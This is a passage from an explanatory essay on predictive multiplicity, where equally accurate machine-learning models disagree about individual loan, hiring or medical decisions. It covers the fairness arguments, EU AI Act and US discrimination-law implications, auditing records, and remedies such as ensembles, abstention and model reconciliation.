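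If using an inefficient method wrongs nobody, choosing between two equally profitable models can hardly wrong anyone. Jain, Wang and colleagues, who include Creel, use the same definition of arbitrariness but still think relying on a single model may be unfair for other reasons, for example because many institutions use it at once.

Black and colleagues' applicant, however, objects that the lender imposed a serious loss on her when it could just as easily have approved her, and that accuracy can't explain why, which is different from complaining about inefficiency. Black and colleagues also point out that American credit laws seem designed to prevent careless decisions even when an applicant could go to another lender. That doesn't refute Creel and Hellman, because a law can have good practical grounds without reflecting a moral right. But someone who thinks lenders owe applicants a minimum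 of care can accept everything Creel and Hellman say about efficiency and still object to a lender that never looked for alternative models.

The argument also fits some institutions better than others. Unlike a lender, a doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest. Lockfisch and colleagues ask whether patients have a right to consistent treatment, and argue that nobody can meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale varies between equally valid models. That seems too strong, since patients often consent to treatment based on an uncertain diagnosis. But if half of comparable models would have given a different diagnosis, the patient would want to know that before consenting.

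Even a lender can give an applicant grounds for complaint by inviting her to rely on what it tells her. Suppose it says that it would have approved her if she had earned $10,000 more. She takes a second job to earn it and reapplies, but the lender has since retrained its model with a new random seed and now rejects her. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues warn that multiplicity can make such advice worthless even when nothing else has changed. On Creel and Hellman's account, she could complain that the lender misled her.

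### Accidents and lotteries

Black and colleagues object to an unconsidered choice of model but not to a deliberate lottery. They quote Perry and Zarsky's remark that "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned".

A default seed and a deliberate lottery may look identical to the applicant. If the seed is equally likely to produce Model 1, 2 or 3, A has a one-in-three chance of refusal, the same as if the lender trains all three models and picks one at random. But to hold a lottery, the lender has to find the alternatives and check that they are equally good. It can then also notice if one is better in another way, for example because it makes fewer mistakes about one group. If so, the lender has a reason to use that model and no justification for a lottery. If not, the lottery still provides no reason why A lost and C won, but people who accept a fair lottery don't expect one.

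### Who is entitled to which model

If the lender replaces Model 1 with Model 2, C, who would have repaid, loses a loan and may feel cheated. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose argument Black and colleagues discuss, argues that no one is entitled to one model over an equally accurate one. On this view, the lender never owed C the use of Model 1.

The same reasoning also helps the people whom Model 1 refuses, such as A. If accuracy doesn't entitle C to Model 1, it doesn't require A to accept Model 1 either, though it also doesn't entitle A to Model 2. Whoever chooses between the models has to rely on other reasons or use a fair procedure.

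Sokol and colleagues explore what would happen if A got her way. They call a model "cross-model fair" to a person if every equally good model gives her the same prediction. Where the models disagree, she can argue for the most favourable one. Sokol and colleagues connect this with the presumption of innocence and with Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If 1 stands for the favourable prediction and S for the set of equally good models, the rule is:

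f*(x) = the largest f(x) over all f in S

Several applicants can make this argument, and no single model can satisfy them all. Model 1 refuses A, Model 2 refuses C and Model 3 refuses F, though all three applicants would have repaid. To satisfy them all, the lender would have to approve everyone whom at least one model approves, which is everyone except J. It would then also lend to B, D and G, who default, and its accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%. The combined rule is less accurate than the individual models, so applicants can't defend it by appealing to equal accuracy.

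Sokol and colleagues tested the rule on models that developers had run on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments. The models used two credit datasets and the Adult census dataset. Accuracy fell in nearly every comparison, by up to 15%. The main exception was a German credit dataset in which 70% of people have the favourable outcome, so approving more people improved the weaker models. If the model class is flexible enough, the rule could approve everybody. Sokol and colleagues suggest limiting which models count, but whoever sets the limits also decides who has grounds to complain.

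The presumption of innocence suits punishment better than lending. Singh and Castillo relied on a similar principle when they proposed giving each prisoner the lowest of 78 risk scores. No such principle requires a bank to resolve every doubt in the borrower's favour, and a hospital with 250 places can't offer one to everyone whom at least one model would select.

### Claims to scarce goods

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims to scarce goods. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to her in fairness, for example because she needs or merits it. Unlike a right, which settles what others must do, a claim has to be weighed against other people's claims, but it still counts when someone else gets the good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney,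 a doctor who gives it to the first ignores the second patient's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to receiving the kidney. If one patient's claim is somewhat stronger, she should have a better chance, but the other should still have some chance.

Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. Jain, Creel and Wilson illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney and whose claims to it depend on their chances of survival. If those chances are 51% and 49%, it seems harsh to give the second patient no hope of the kidney, but if they are 99% and 1%, it would be terrible for the second patient to win the lottery.

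The difference can't lie in the expected loss of life. If each patient's chance of winning equals her chance of survival, the lottery lowers the probability that the kidney saves someone by the same amount in both cases:

- 51% and 49%: 0.51 − (0.51² + 0.49²) = 0.0098
- 99% and 1%: 0.99 − (0.99² + 0.01²) = 0.0098

Hooker's objection must therefore be that the stronger claimant is wronged in the rare case that she loses. Jain, Creel and Wilson respond with a partial lottery, like the one in the hospital simulation, in which only people near the cut-off enter the draw.

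Unlike Broome's lottery, drawing a model at random can give people with equal claims unequal chances. Suppose everyone who would repay has an equal claim to a loan. A random draw among the three models makes approval certain for E, H and I, but gives A, C and F only a two-in-three chance. Jain, Wang and colleagues say that selecting people by score gives too much weight to the claims of those who look safe and too little to the claims of those who look risky. They want an institution to be ready to compensate people whose claims it failed to respect.

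Institutions can only predict how strong a person's claim is. Jain, Creel and Wilson report that 95% of people in a newer set of census records have a combination of features that occurs among both high and low earners. They suggest that always favouring the higher prediction can amount to stereotyping, and that the benefit an institution gives up by holding a lottery may be illusory. That is plausible near the cut-off, where predictions barely differ, but not further away. In the hospital simulation, an ordinary lottery would have given far fewer places to qualified patients than the models did.

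They do not recommend lotteries for criminal justice. A court has to judge each defendant on the evidence, and defendants aren't competing with one another for acquittals.

The lender could instead follow the priority view, which holds that institutions should put improvements for the worst-off first. Jain, Wang and colleagues point out that among selections that serve equally many qualified people, some do more for those who suffer most. If A is poor and C is rich, the lender has a reason to prefer Model 2 to Model 1, other things being equal, and can explain that reason to C. A lender that held a lottery would be ignoring this reason. On the claims view, though, C may have as strong a claim as A and should not be left without a chance. To apply the priority view, the lender also needs some knowledge of who would benefit, since a loan that a poor borrower can't repay may leave her worse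 off than a refusal.

### Refused everywhere

Creel and Hellman defend arbitrary decisions only when they are isolated. A manager who hires only people who enjoy puns excludes a candidate who doesn't from one job, but a quirk in a model used by a thousand employers can exclude her from jobs at all of them. According to Jain, Creel and Wilson, more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used hiring tools from the same vendor, HireVue, in 2023. Companies that build their own models may also reject the same people if those models are trained on the same data.

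Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from a large share of the opportunities in an important part of life is objectionable on many moral theories, whether they emphasise freedom, capabilities or equal social standing. The objection grows stronger with the extent of the exclusion and the importance of what the person loses. It applies to rational models too, but arbitrariness matters indirectly, because a harm this serious needs a justification and an arbitrary model has none.

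Multiplicity strengthens this argument, because lenders could often avoid the harm at little cost. Suppose A applies to three lenders:

| | All use one randomly drawn model | Each draws its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three refuse A | 1/3 = 33% | (1/3)³ = 4% |
| Chance that at least one approves A | 67% | 96% |
| Expected number of refusals | 1 | 1 |

Separate draws spread refusals out without reducing their expected number, which matters a great deal to someone who needs only one loan. They also help B, who will default, by raising B's chance of finding a willing lender from 33% to 70%, though the expected number of loans to B stays the same. J gains nothing because every model refuses J, just as no model selected some patients in the hospital simulation.

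It is less clear who commits the wrong. If one lender does no wrong by refusing A, and no lender alone can shut A out of the market, then responsibility must lie with the lenders together, the vendor or the state. Creel and Hellman would welcome laws that stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector.

Disagreement between institutions can therefore be seen as a fault or a protection. Black and colleagues discuss a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign of arbitrary assessment. Black and colleagues think much of the disagreement probably comes from multiplicity, and these differences also make it less likely that every lender will refuse the same person.

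### Features, seeds and noisy records

An applicant loses the same loan whether the cause was an unexamined feature, a random seed or noisy data, but what the lender could have done differs. A lender that used a postcode out of habit neglected reasons it could have considered. There are no such reasons for choosing one seed over another, but the lender may still be at fault for letting a serious decision depend on one seed when it could have tried others. If the records were noisy, the lender may have done everything possible, and the applicant's best objection is that such weak evidence shouldn't decide the application.

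Unexamined features often do more harm than random seeds. Their effects tend to run in one direction, as when removing race from the admissions model moved places from some groups to others. Many lenders may also use the same unexamined features, while their seeds usually differ.

But that ordering can reverse. If one vendor sells a single trained model to a hundred employers, the model's random seed affects applicants to all of them. Firms that train on the same records also share any chance patterns in them. Creel and Hellman imagine a dataset in which the few graduates of one college happened to be terrible employees. A model that learned this pattern would reject later graduates of that college wherever employers used it.

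### Compared with human decisions

People decide arbitrarily too. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite evidence that judges disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own past decisions about similar ones. If a loan applicant objects that her result depended on a random seed, a human decision might have depended just as much on which loan officer opened her file. This comparison can show that the model is no worse than the officers, but not that either is fair.

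Human inconsistency has one advantage over a fixed model, because the next loan officer may correct the last one's mistake, while the model repeats it. Jain, Creel and Wilson still reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a designed lottery, because prejudice concentrates bad outcomes on marginalised groups and nothing ensures that people with stronger claims get better chances. A lender can retrain a model a hundred times to find out how much a decision depends on chance. It can't do that with a loan officer, so it has less excuse for not knowing how arbitrary its model is.

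### When one group bears more of it

Arbitrariness sometimes affects one group more than others, as it affected men in one set of census records. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues argue that this can itself amount to discrimination when the more affected group is a protected one. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi conclude from their review that such differences make existing inequalities worse.

But more stable predictions are not always better for a group. Suppose a lender approves half the applicants in each of two groups, and all of them would have repaid. In the first group, every model approves the same half. In the second, each person has a 50% chance of approval, depending on which model the lender uses. Only the second group faces arbitrary decisions, and its members will find it harder to plan. Yet on Broome's view the lender treats that group more fairly, because people with equal claims have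 equal chances, while half of the first group has no chance.

Now suppose that only half of each group would repay, and that in the first group the models always approve the half that would. The second group's instability then does harm, because people who would have repaid lose loans to people who default. An auditor who finds that one group's predictions are less stable therefore also needs to know who in each group would have repaid.

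## Who must answer for the choice of model

A refused applicant usually learns only how one model assessed her file. Two American laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, require a lender that turns her down to send her a notice with its main reasons. Suppose A's notice states that her debts are too high for her income. That may be exactly how Model 1 reached its prediction, but it doesn't explain why the lender used Model 1 when the equally accurate Model 2 would have approved her from the same file.

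Black and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from justifying the lender's method of making decisions. On their reading of the two laws, lenders owe every refused applicant an explanation, but they have to justify their method only when someone claims that its effects are discriminatory. The duty to explain may still discipline lenders indirectly, because an applicant who is given a strange reason may ask what it has to do with repayment.

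Multiplicity weakens the discipline that having to give reasons imposes on lenders. Because two models can make identical predictions from different features, a lender could search for a model whose reasons sound sensible while still refusing the same people. Its notices would describe the model accurately without revealing the search.

The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. It doesn't mention the other models the developer could have used.

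### Advice that a new model can undo

A notice is also meant to help the applicant do better next time, a goal researchers call recourse. One proposal is for lenders to name a change that would have led to approval, such as a higher income. But this advice is based on the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time she reapplies.

In an invented example, a lender approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 30%. It puts an applicant's risk at 34%, and each extra $10,000 of income would lower that by 5 points. When the lender retrains the model, her predicted risk moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If these movements follow a bell curve around the current prediction, her chances are:

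| Extra income | Risk under the current model | Chance that the retrained model approves her |
|---|---|---|
| Just over $8,000 | Just under 30% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 29% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 24% | 98% |

Advice based on the smallest sufficient change is the least reliable, because it puts the applicant barely past the threshold, where a slightly different model is most likely to refuse her. Safer advice would require her to increase her income by more than twice as much.

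Earlier research had shown that advice can fail when the population or the economy changes. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues warn that it can fail even when neither changes, though they argue this from reasoning and did not test how often it happens. Their warning is plausible because experiments show that predictions near a threshold often flip when a model is retrained.

Even models that give every applicant the same decision can differ in what a rejected applicant must change to be approved. One might rely on the age of her oldest account, which she can't change, and another on her card balances, which she can pay down. Black and colleagues suggest that lenders choose models that rely on features people can control. But a model that makes approval easier for one applicant may make it harder for another, who can then ask why the lender chose it. A lender could at least honour its advice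 to applicants for a fixed period, even if it changes models.

### "Specific persons" in the AI Act

The AI Act asks more of developers than an explanation. Its high-risk category covers most systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide admission to a university. The Act separates providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it, though one organisation can be both. Most of the duties fall on providers. Three of them concern performance, in the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke compiled in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

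- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.
- Article 13 requires the instructions to cover, "when appropriate", the system's performance regarding "specific persons or groups of persons" for whom the provider intends it.
- Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for the authorities, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" as well as the overall level expected.

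Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude from these provisions that providers must report performance for individuals. They start from the Act's broad idea of accuracy. The European Commission has asked standards bodies to treat accuracy as a system's ability to perform its task, not merely as the share of correct predictions. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if good models split evenly over a job applicant, none of them can perform that task reliably for her, however accurate they are overall. They therefore propose that providers give deployers a tool that calculates each new person's conflict ratio, the share of comparable models on the minority side. Deployers would send cases with a high ratio to a human.

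Frohnapfel and colleagues concede that the Act gives no criteria for selecting the individuals. They also doubt that a provider's tests on particular people would tell a deployer much about the other people it later assesses. They therefore want a tool that works on everyone, though they acknowledge that using it would go beyond deployers' present duties.

When they quote Article 13 and Annex IV, they replace the words "or groups of persons" with an ellipsis. With those words restored, the provisions could simply mean kinds of people, such as women over 60 or applicants with short credit histories. Several features of the Act favour this reading:

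- Providers must complete the documentation before they put the system on the market, when they can't know who will apply for a loan.
- Article 10 uses nearly the same phrase when it requires datasets to have suitable statistical properties for the "persons or groups of persons" concerned. Statistical properties describe populations.
- A credit model usually makes one prediction about a person, which turns out right or wrong. A degree of accuracy needs many predictions.

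The best textual argument for Frohnapfel's reading is that the drafters would not have needed "specific persons" alongside "groups of persons" unless it added something. But the phrase could add something without covering every loan applicant. For example, a provider might build a monitor for one known patient, and its accuracy over thousands of readings would be a matter of degree.

The rival reading therefore fits a credit or hiring model better. Reporting the conflict ratio would also be an odd way to meet a duty to report accuracy, because the ratio measures only disagreement. In the Catalan prison study, the people all 78 models flagged had a conflict ratio of zero, but the prediction about them was hardly more accurate than a coin toss.

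Other parts of the Act give the proposal firmer support. Article 13 also requires providers to describe the limitations of a system's performance and, where applicable, to help deployers interpret its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to disregard its output in a particular situation. If a provider knows that comparable models give different predictions for applicants with short credit histories, it could report this as a limitation, and an overseer could consider that warning when reviewing such an application. This argument works even if "specific persons" means kinds of people, but it is untested because no court has interpreted these duties.

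### Retraining, delays and older systems

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but it ties consistency to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system that stays 80% accurate after each update could meet the accuracy part of this requirement even if a different 20% of people get wrong predictions each time. Retraining might therefore reverse an applicant's result for no reason without breaching that part.

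An update might not trigger a new assessment either. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that planned for monthly retraining could probably retrain with new seeds every month without meeting that definition. A bank that buys the system and substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties and must answer for the model.

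None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. As the National Law Review reported that month, the regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit, employment and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The amendment did not change the wording about specific persons.

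Many models may remain exempt after the duties take effect. A private lender's system already in use on that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new seed or another year of data counts as a significant design change. If neither does, a lender could keep replacing its model in these ways and remain exempt.

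### Less discriminatory alternatives

American discrimination law comes closer to asking why a lender did not use another model, but it asks on behalf of groups. It recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment includes using a protected characteristic, such as race, as a basis for decisions. Disparate impact means that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. A disparate-impact case generally has three steps:

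1. The person suing shows that the practice has a disproportionate effect.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, often by showing that its model predicts default well.
3. The lender can still lose if an alternative would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

Multiplicity matters most at the third step. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and an equally accurate model would approve 56% and 48%. The lender can't justify the larger gap by accuracy, because it could have had the same accuracy with the smaller one. Black and colleagues conclude that lenders are at legal risk if they don't adopt the least discriminatory of their equally accurate models. Jain and colleagues add that some courts have expected defendants to make a reasonable search for alternatives themselves.

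The doctrine would not help A, because switching among the three models in the ten-applicant example leaves both groups' approval rates unchanged. Her complaint that an equally good model would have approved her does not support a disparate-impact claim unless the lender's choice also harmed a protected group.

Canadian law might go a little further. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues argue that an employer could be discriminating if its model's predictions are more arbitrary for a protected group, because members of that group find it harder to plan their applications. The arbitrariness itself would then count as an adverse effect, though the law would still protect individuals only as members of the group.

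### No single model as the baseline

A lender that switches to the less discriminatory model will refuse some people whom the old model would have approved. They might object that the lender took their loans away because of race. Black and colleagues report the legal scholar Pauline Kim's reply that this complaint needs a "clear baseline", a correct model that the lender departed from. If several models are equally accurate, none of them is the correct one, and choosing the one with the smallest disparity needs no special legal justification.

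Kim's argument is strongest while the lender is still developing its model and the candidate models are equally accurate. If the fairer model is three points less accurate, a rejected applicant can argue that the more accurate one is the baseline. She can argue the same about a model that has been in use for years, especially if the lender encouraged people to rely on it. A lender that sets different thresholds for applicants of different races is doing more than choosing among equally accurate models, because race then enters into each decision.

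### The American position since 2022

Black and colleagues, describing credit law as it stood in 2022, noted that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact and that the principle came from official guidance on the Act. A later administration can therefore withdraw the principle more easily than if it were written into the Act.

Federal policy has since turned against such claims. In an executive order of April 2025, the president told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, proposed rules that would no longer recognise disparate-impact claims. A lender therefore can't rely on the 2022 account and has to check the current rules.

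Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal that statute or stop private plaintiffs from suing under it. States can also bring their own cases, and for some lenders state law may now be a greater legal risk than federal law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over allegations that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

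### Finding a model that stays fairer

A fairer alternative is useful only if a developer can find it and it stays fairer in use. Black and colleagues cite research on real tasks in criminal justice, housing and education in which developers could reduce disparities by choosing among equally accurate models. They warn that changing the features may not achieve this, because the remaining features may reproduce the same predictions. This could happen, for example, if tools for predicting reoffending ignored arrests for nonviolent offences, as experts have proposed in order to shrink racial gaps. Developers therefore need to set a target for the gap itself.

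Jain and colleagues point to research showing that a model chosen because it discriminates less on test data may discriminate more in use. One reason is that a model's measured gap between groups can be small by chance. Suppose a lender has 100 equally accurate models, each of which would have a 10-point gap between two groups' approval rates in use. The lender tests them on 500 people from each group, and each model approves about half of the people in each group. The measured gap typically differs from the true gap by about 3 points. If these errors were independent across models, the model with the smallest measured gap would show a gap of only about 2 points, but its gap in use would still be 10.

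Real models tested on the same people have much of their chance error in common, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller. The lender can check for exaggeration by measuring the chosen model's gap on people whose data wasn't used to choose it. This check won't protect against a change in who applies.

A search can also miss alternatives. In Jain's hospital simulation, even the fairest selection from any of the models chose Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it chose. Jain and colleagues then constructed a selection that served just as many qualified patients, but whose Black patients had about 0.9 times as many chronic illnesses as its White patients. To do so, they had to know who would be ill the following year, which the hospital could not have known at the time. The selection is therefore weak evidence that the hospital passed over an available alternative. It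 does show that failing to find a fairer model among a few thousand candidates doesn't prove the disparity was necessary, since better data might have revealed one.

### Reporting only the best result

A developer who wants to look fair can use the same freedom dishonestly. She can train 100 models and publish the smallest fairness gap without mentioning the other 99. She can also keep one model and change the test. Simson and colleagues' 28 fairness tests gave widely different results for nearly every model, so a developer who tried them all could usually find one that made her model look fair.

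A company defending a large gap has the opposite incentive. It can run a short search over a narrow range of settings and report that it found nothing fairer. Black and colleagues also describe a developer who removes a controversial feature and then finds a new model that preserves the old disparities. The company can then present its procedure as fair.

Simson's results show how much room companies have for selective reporting, but not how often they do it. An outsider can rarely detect this from a published figure, because the figure may be correct for the model and test described and still mislead by leaving out the other results.

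### Records that would expose it

Black and colleagues propose that developers write down a "meta-rule", a set of requirements that any acceptable model must meet, with a reason for each. Their example for a lender requires accuracy above 95%, features only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates, meaning the model approves a similar share of the people who would repay in every group. They also want developers to record how much time, money, data and expertise they had, so that an outsider can judge whether their search for a model was reasonable.

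A meta-rule written after the results are in could describe whichever model the developer already preferred. An auditor therefore needs to know when the developer wrote it and what else she tried. The AI Act requires some of the relevant records:

| Record | What an auditor could check | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plan naming the metric, groups, tolerance and test data | Whether the developer chose the test after seeing results | Testing against "prior defined metrics" (Article 9) |
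| Log of every model trained, with its seed, settings and results | Whether the published result was an exception | Test logs and signed, dated test reports (Annex IV) |
| Reasons for the final choice and limits on the search | Whether the developer looked seriously for alternatives | Rationale for key design choices (Annex IV) |
| Code, data versions and saved models | Whether the results can be reproduced | Description of development methods and data (Annex IV) |

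The second row matters most and has the weakest legal support. Annex IV requires "all test reports" for "the AI system", but a provider could take that to mean only the version it sells and leave out the 99 discarded models. The automatic logs required by Article 12 would not cover those models either, because they record events in the system's operation rather than the developer's experiments.

Few outsiders will see the records before a system goes on sale. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body, so a provider of credit-scoring software checks its own compliance. It must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents they need for their work through the authority that supervises the market, but the Act doesn't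 give this access to applicants who are refused credit. Smaller companies can file the documentation in a simplified form, which could leave out details of the search unless the Commission's template requires them.

An auditor with the code and data can rerun the pipeline 50 times with new seeds and compare the fairness gaps, rather than trust the log. If the published model were an ordinary result of that pipeline, there would be only a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, that its gap would be smaller than all 50 others. A gap that small would strongly suggest that the developer selected the model for it.

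Discrimination law may encourage that very selection. The auditor can test the published model and the 50 reruns on new applicants to see whether the improvement is real or due to chance. If the published model is fairer, it should keep most of its advantage. If the developer merely picked the luckiest test result, the model's gap should move back towards those of the other models.

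## Remedies and how they have performed

An auditor can rerun a lender's pipeline to find out whether the published model was unusual. The lender can use the same reruns to decide what to do about applicants on whom the models disagree. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally accurate models with the same features and model class, each with a new random seed and bootstrap sample. For one applicant, 55 models predict default and 45 predict repayment.

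The lender could fix the seed, keep one model and ignore the rest, but that would hide the conflict between the models' predictions without reducing it. Logistic regression can also hide this conflict, even though it has no seed.

### Voting and averaging

In bagging, which Breiman introduced, the lender trains many models on bootstrap samples and adopts the majority's prediction. If 55 models reject the applicant and 45 approve her, the lender rejects her. The lender could instead average the predicted risks and apply its threshold to the average, which can change the decision. If the 55 models put her risk at 31% and the other 45 put it at 20%, the average is about 26%, and the lender approves her if its threshold is 30%. Cooper and colleagues tried both rules in their 2023 experiments and saw no major differences in overall results.

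*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) compared several ways of using 25 good models from five model classes on four standard datasets. Drawing a model at random for each person was 1% to 4% less accurate than averaging the predictions of all 25. Majority voting came within 1% of averaging on every dataset. The single model with the best validation accuracy was more accurate than averaging on three of the four datasets.

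An ensemble's decision can also change by chance when it is rebuilt from newly trained models. Suppose each new model has a 55% chance of refusing the applicant, independently of the others. The table shows how often a rebuilt ensemble would approve her.

| Models in the vote | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 11 | 37% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 1,001 | Less than 0.1% |

If 55% of models would refuse a person, a majority vote of 101 models would still approve them about one time in six. A very large vote would give a repeatable result, but it would make refusal certain on the basis of a slim majority, and new training records could change the 55%.

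Stability can also reduce an applicant's chance of getting a loan elsewhere. If three lenders each use one independently trained model with a 55% chance of refusing her, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.55³, or 17%. If each lender instead uses the majority vote of 101 such models, the chance is about 60%.

### Abstaining when models disagree

Cooper and colleagues changed bagging so that the ensemble can withhold a prediction. The developer:

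1. chooses a minimum self-consistency, such as 0.75;
2. trains about 100 models on bootstrap samples;
3. calculates each new person's self-consistency from the models' votes;
4. returns the majority prediction if self-consistency reaches the minimum, and otherwise passes the case to another process, such as a human reviewer.

The applicant's self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 55 × 45)/(100 × 99) = 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so the ensemble abstains. At least 86 of the 100 models would have to agree to meet the threshold.

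With random forests on Old Adult, the average single forest misclassified about 17% of people. The ensemble misclassified about 8% of those for whom it made a prediction, and the error rate among those it set aside was close to 40%. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving out hard cases, which somebody still has to decide. On COMPAS, the same rule would set aside about half of all cases.

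To reduce abstentions, Cooper and colleagues also tried "super ensembles", in which each voter is itself a majority vote. On the Old Adult dataset, these abstained less often and at more similar rates for men and women, but their error rose to 14%.

A super ensemble can make an uncertain prediction look confident. If the models are independent and each voter combines 101 of them, a voter refuses the applicant 84% of the time. Her self-consistency is then 0.74, just below the minimum of 0.75, so the super ensemble still abstains. With 201 models per voter, her self-consistency rises to 0.86 and the super ensemble refuses her, although nothing about her file or the individual models has changed. The 0.75 minimum is therefore much easier to meet for super ensembles than for single models.

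Lockfisch and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule to medical images: an ensemble gave a diagnosis only if all its networks agreed. The ensembles had two, five or ten networks, which differed only in their starting weights. If the same rule were applied to the loan applicant, two models drawn at random would agree half the time, so a two-model ensemble would often miss the conflict. Five models would all agree 7% of the time, and ten would all agree 0.3% of the time.

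They then compared pairs of separate ensembles. A case counted as stable only if both ensembles made a prediction and the predictions matched. On abdominal CT scans, single networks agreed on 93–96% of images, depending on the design, while ensembles of ten agreed on 96–98% of the images that the first ensemble diagnosed. On breast ultrasound, agreement fell with ensembles for two of the four designs, from 90% to 88% and from 89% to 87%.

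A rebuilt ensemble would therefore not have given the same diagnosis for about one in eight of the ultrasound images that one of these ensembles diagnosed, probably in most cases because it abstained. Even slight disagreement among networks often prevents unanimity. If 95% of networks would give a patient the same diagnosis, ten networks will all agree only about 60% of the time, so whether a doctor reviews the image can depend on the networks' random seeds. Abstention also fails to catch mistakes that all the networks share, as happened with some chest X-rays.

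George and colleagues tested abstention based on regret, their measure of how much a predicted probability changes when the training outcomes are redrawn. They simulated outcomes for three real datasets, so they knew the true probabilities. Dropping the people with the highest regret usually made the remaining predictions more accurate. On bank marketing data, this worked almost as well as dropping the people with the largest actual errors, but it was less effective on breast cancer and sleep apnoea data.

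With a very large dataset, a model may need to abstain on far fewer cases. George and colleagues estimated regret for 13 million American home loans. For 98% of them, regret was so low that the predicted probability would typically move by less than one percentage point. For the loans with the highest regret, it would typically move by about 15 points. A lender with such data could send only the least stable cases to its staff.

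### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreement to find errors. If two models give very different risks to a large group of people, the group's actual outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong on average. The developer:

1. finds the past cases in which the two predicted risks differ by more than a chosen margin, ε;
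2. separates the people to whom Model 1 gives the higher risk from those to whom Model 2 does;
3. compares each group's actual rate with each model's average prediction, and picks a model that is clearly wrong about a group;
4. shifts that model's predictions for the group so that their average matches the actual rate;
5. repeats the process until the share of people with such a large difference is below a chosen limit, α.

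Suppose Model 1 gives one tenth of borrowers an average risk of 40%, Model 2 gives the same people 20%, and 22% of them defaulted. The developer lowers Model 1's predictions for this group by 18 percentage points. This reduces Model 1's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, by 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0032. Every correction lowers one model's score, so the process has to end, after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' starting scores.

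If the applicant belongs to this group and the models put her risk at 42% and 21%, the correction lowers the 42% to 24%, and both models now approve her. If they had given 31% and 29%, the procedure would probably have left both predictions unchanged, on opposite sides of the threshold. A later extension by Du, Ngo and Wu also reconciles the decisions based on the predictions.

Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree strongly about many people, at least one of them can be improved. This challenges the idea that a lender has no basis for choosing between them, provided the lender is willing to use a model outside the original class. A corrected decision tree, for example, may no longer be a short list of questions.

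These methods can make predictions agree without making them true. If it rains on half of all days, two forecasters who always give a 50% chance of rain agree perfectly, even if some unknown fact determines each day's weather in advance. Predictions for a few people may also still conflict. Roth and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving the person the more favourable prediction. They think institutions can manage this because there will be few such people. Singh and Castillo's lowest-score policy similarly gives everyone the benefit of the doubt.

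*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports the first tests of reconciliation, comprising 4,517 runs on five datasets. The paired models differed in class, training records or features. Reconciliation took between one and seven rounds, compared with theoretical limits of 344 to 5,256, and generally improved the models' Brier scores. In nearly every run it removed all disagreement on new cases, but Behzad and colleagues counted a disagreement only if two probabilities differed by more than 0.2. Models that gave an applicant risks of 20% and 39% would therefore count as agreeing, although a lender with a 30% threshold would approve her using the first and refuse her using the second.

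To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled two, kept one, reconciled it with a third, and so on. The final model's Brier score was 0.032 lower (better) than that of majority voting and 0.012 lower than that of a randomly chosen model. But it was clearly worse than simple averaging, which scored 0.130 lower. The comparison with voting is somewhat unfair, because a vote returns only 0 or 1 and the Brier score penalises confident errors heavily.

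The order in which the models are reconciled also affects the result. On Old Adult, one order gave a final error of 0.146 and another gave 0.155, so a lender that reconciles its models in random order introduces another arbitrary choice.

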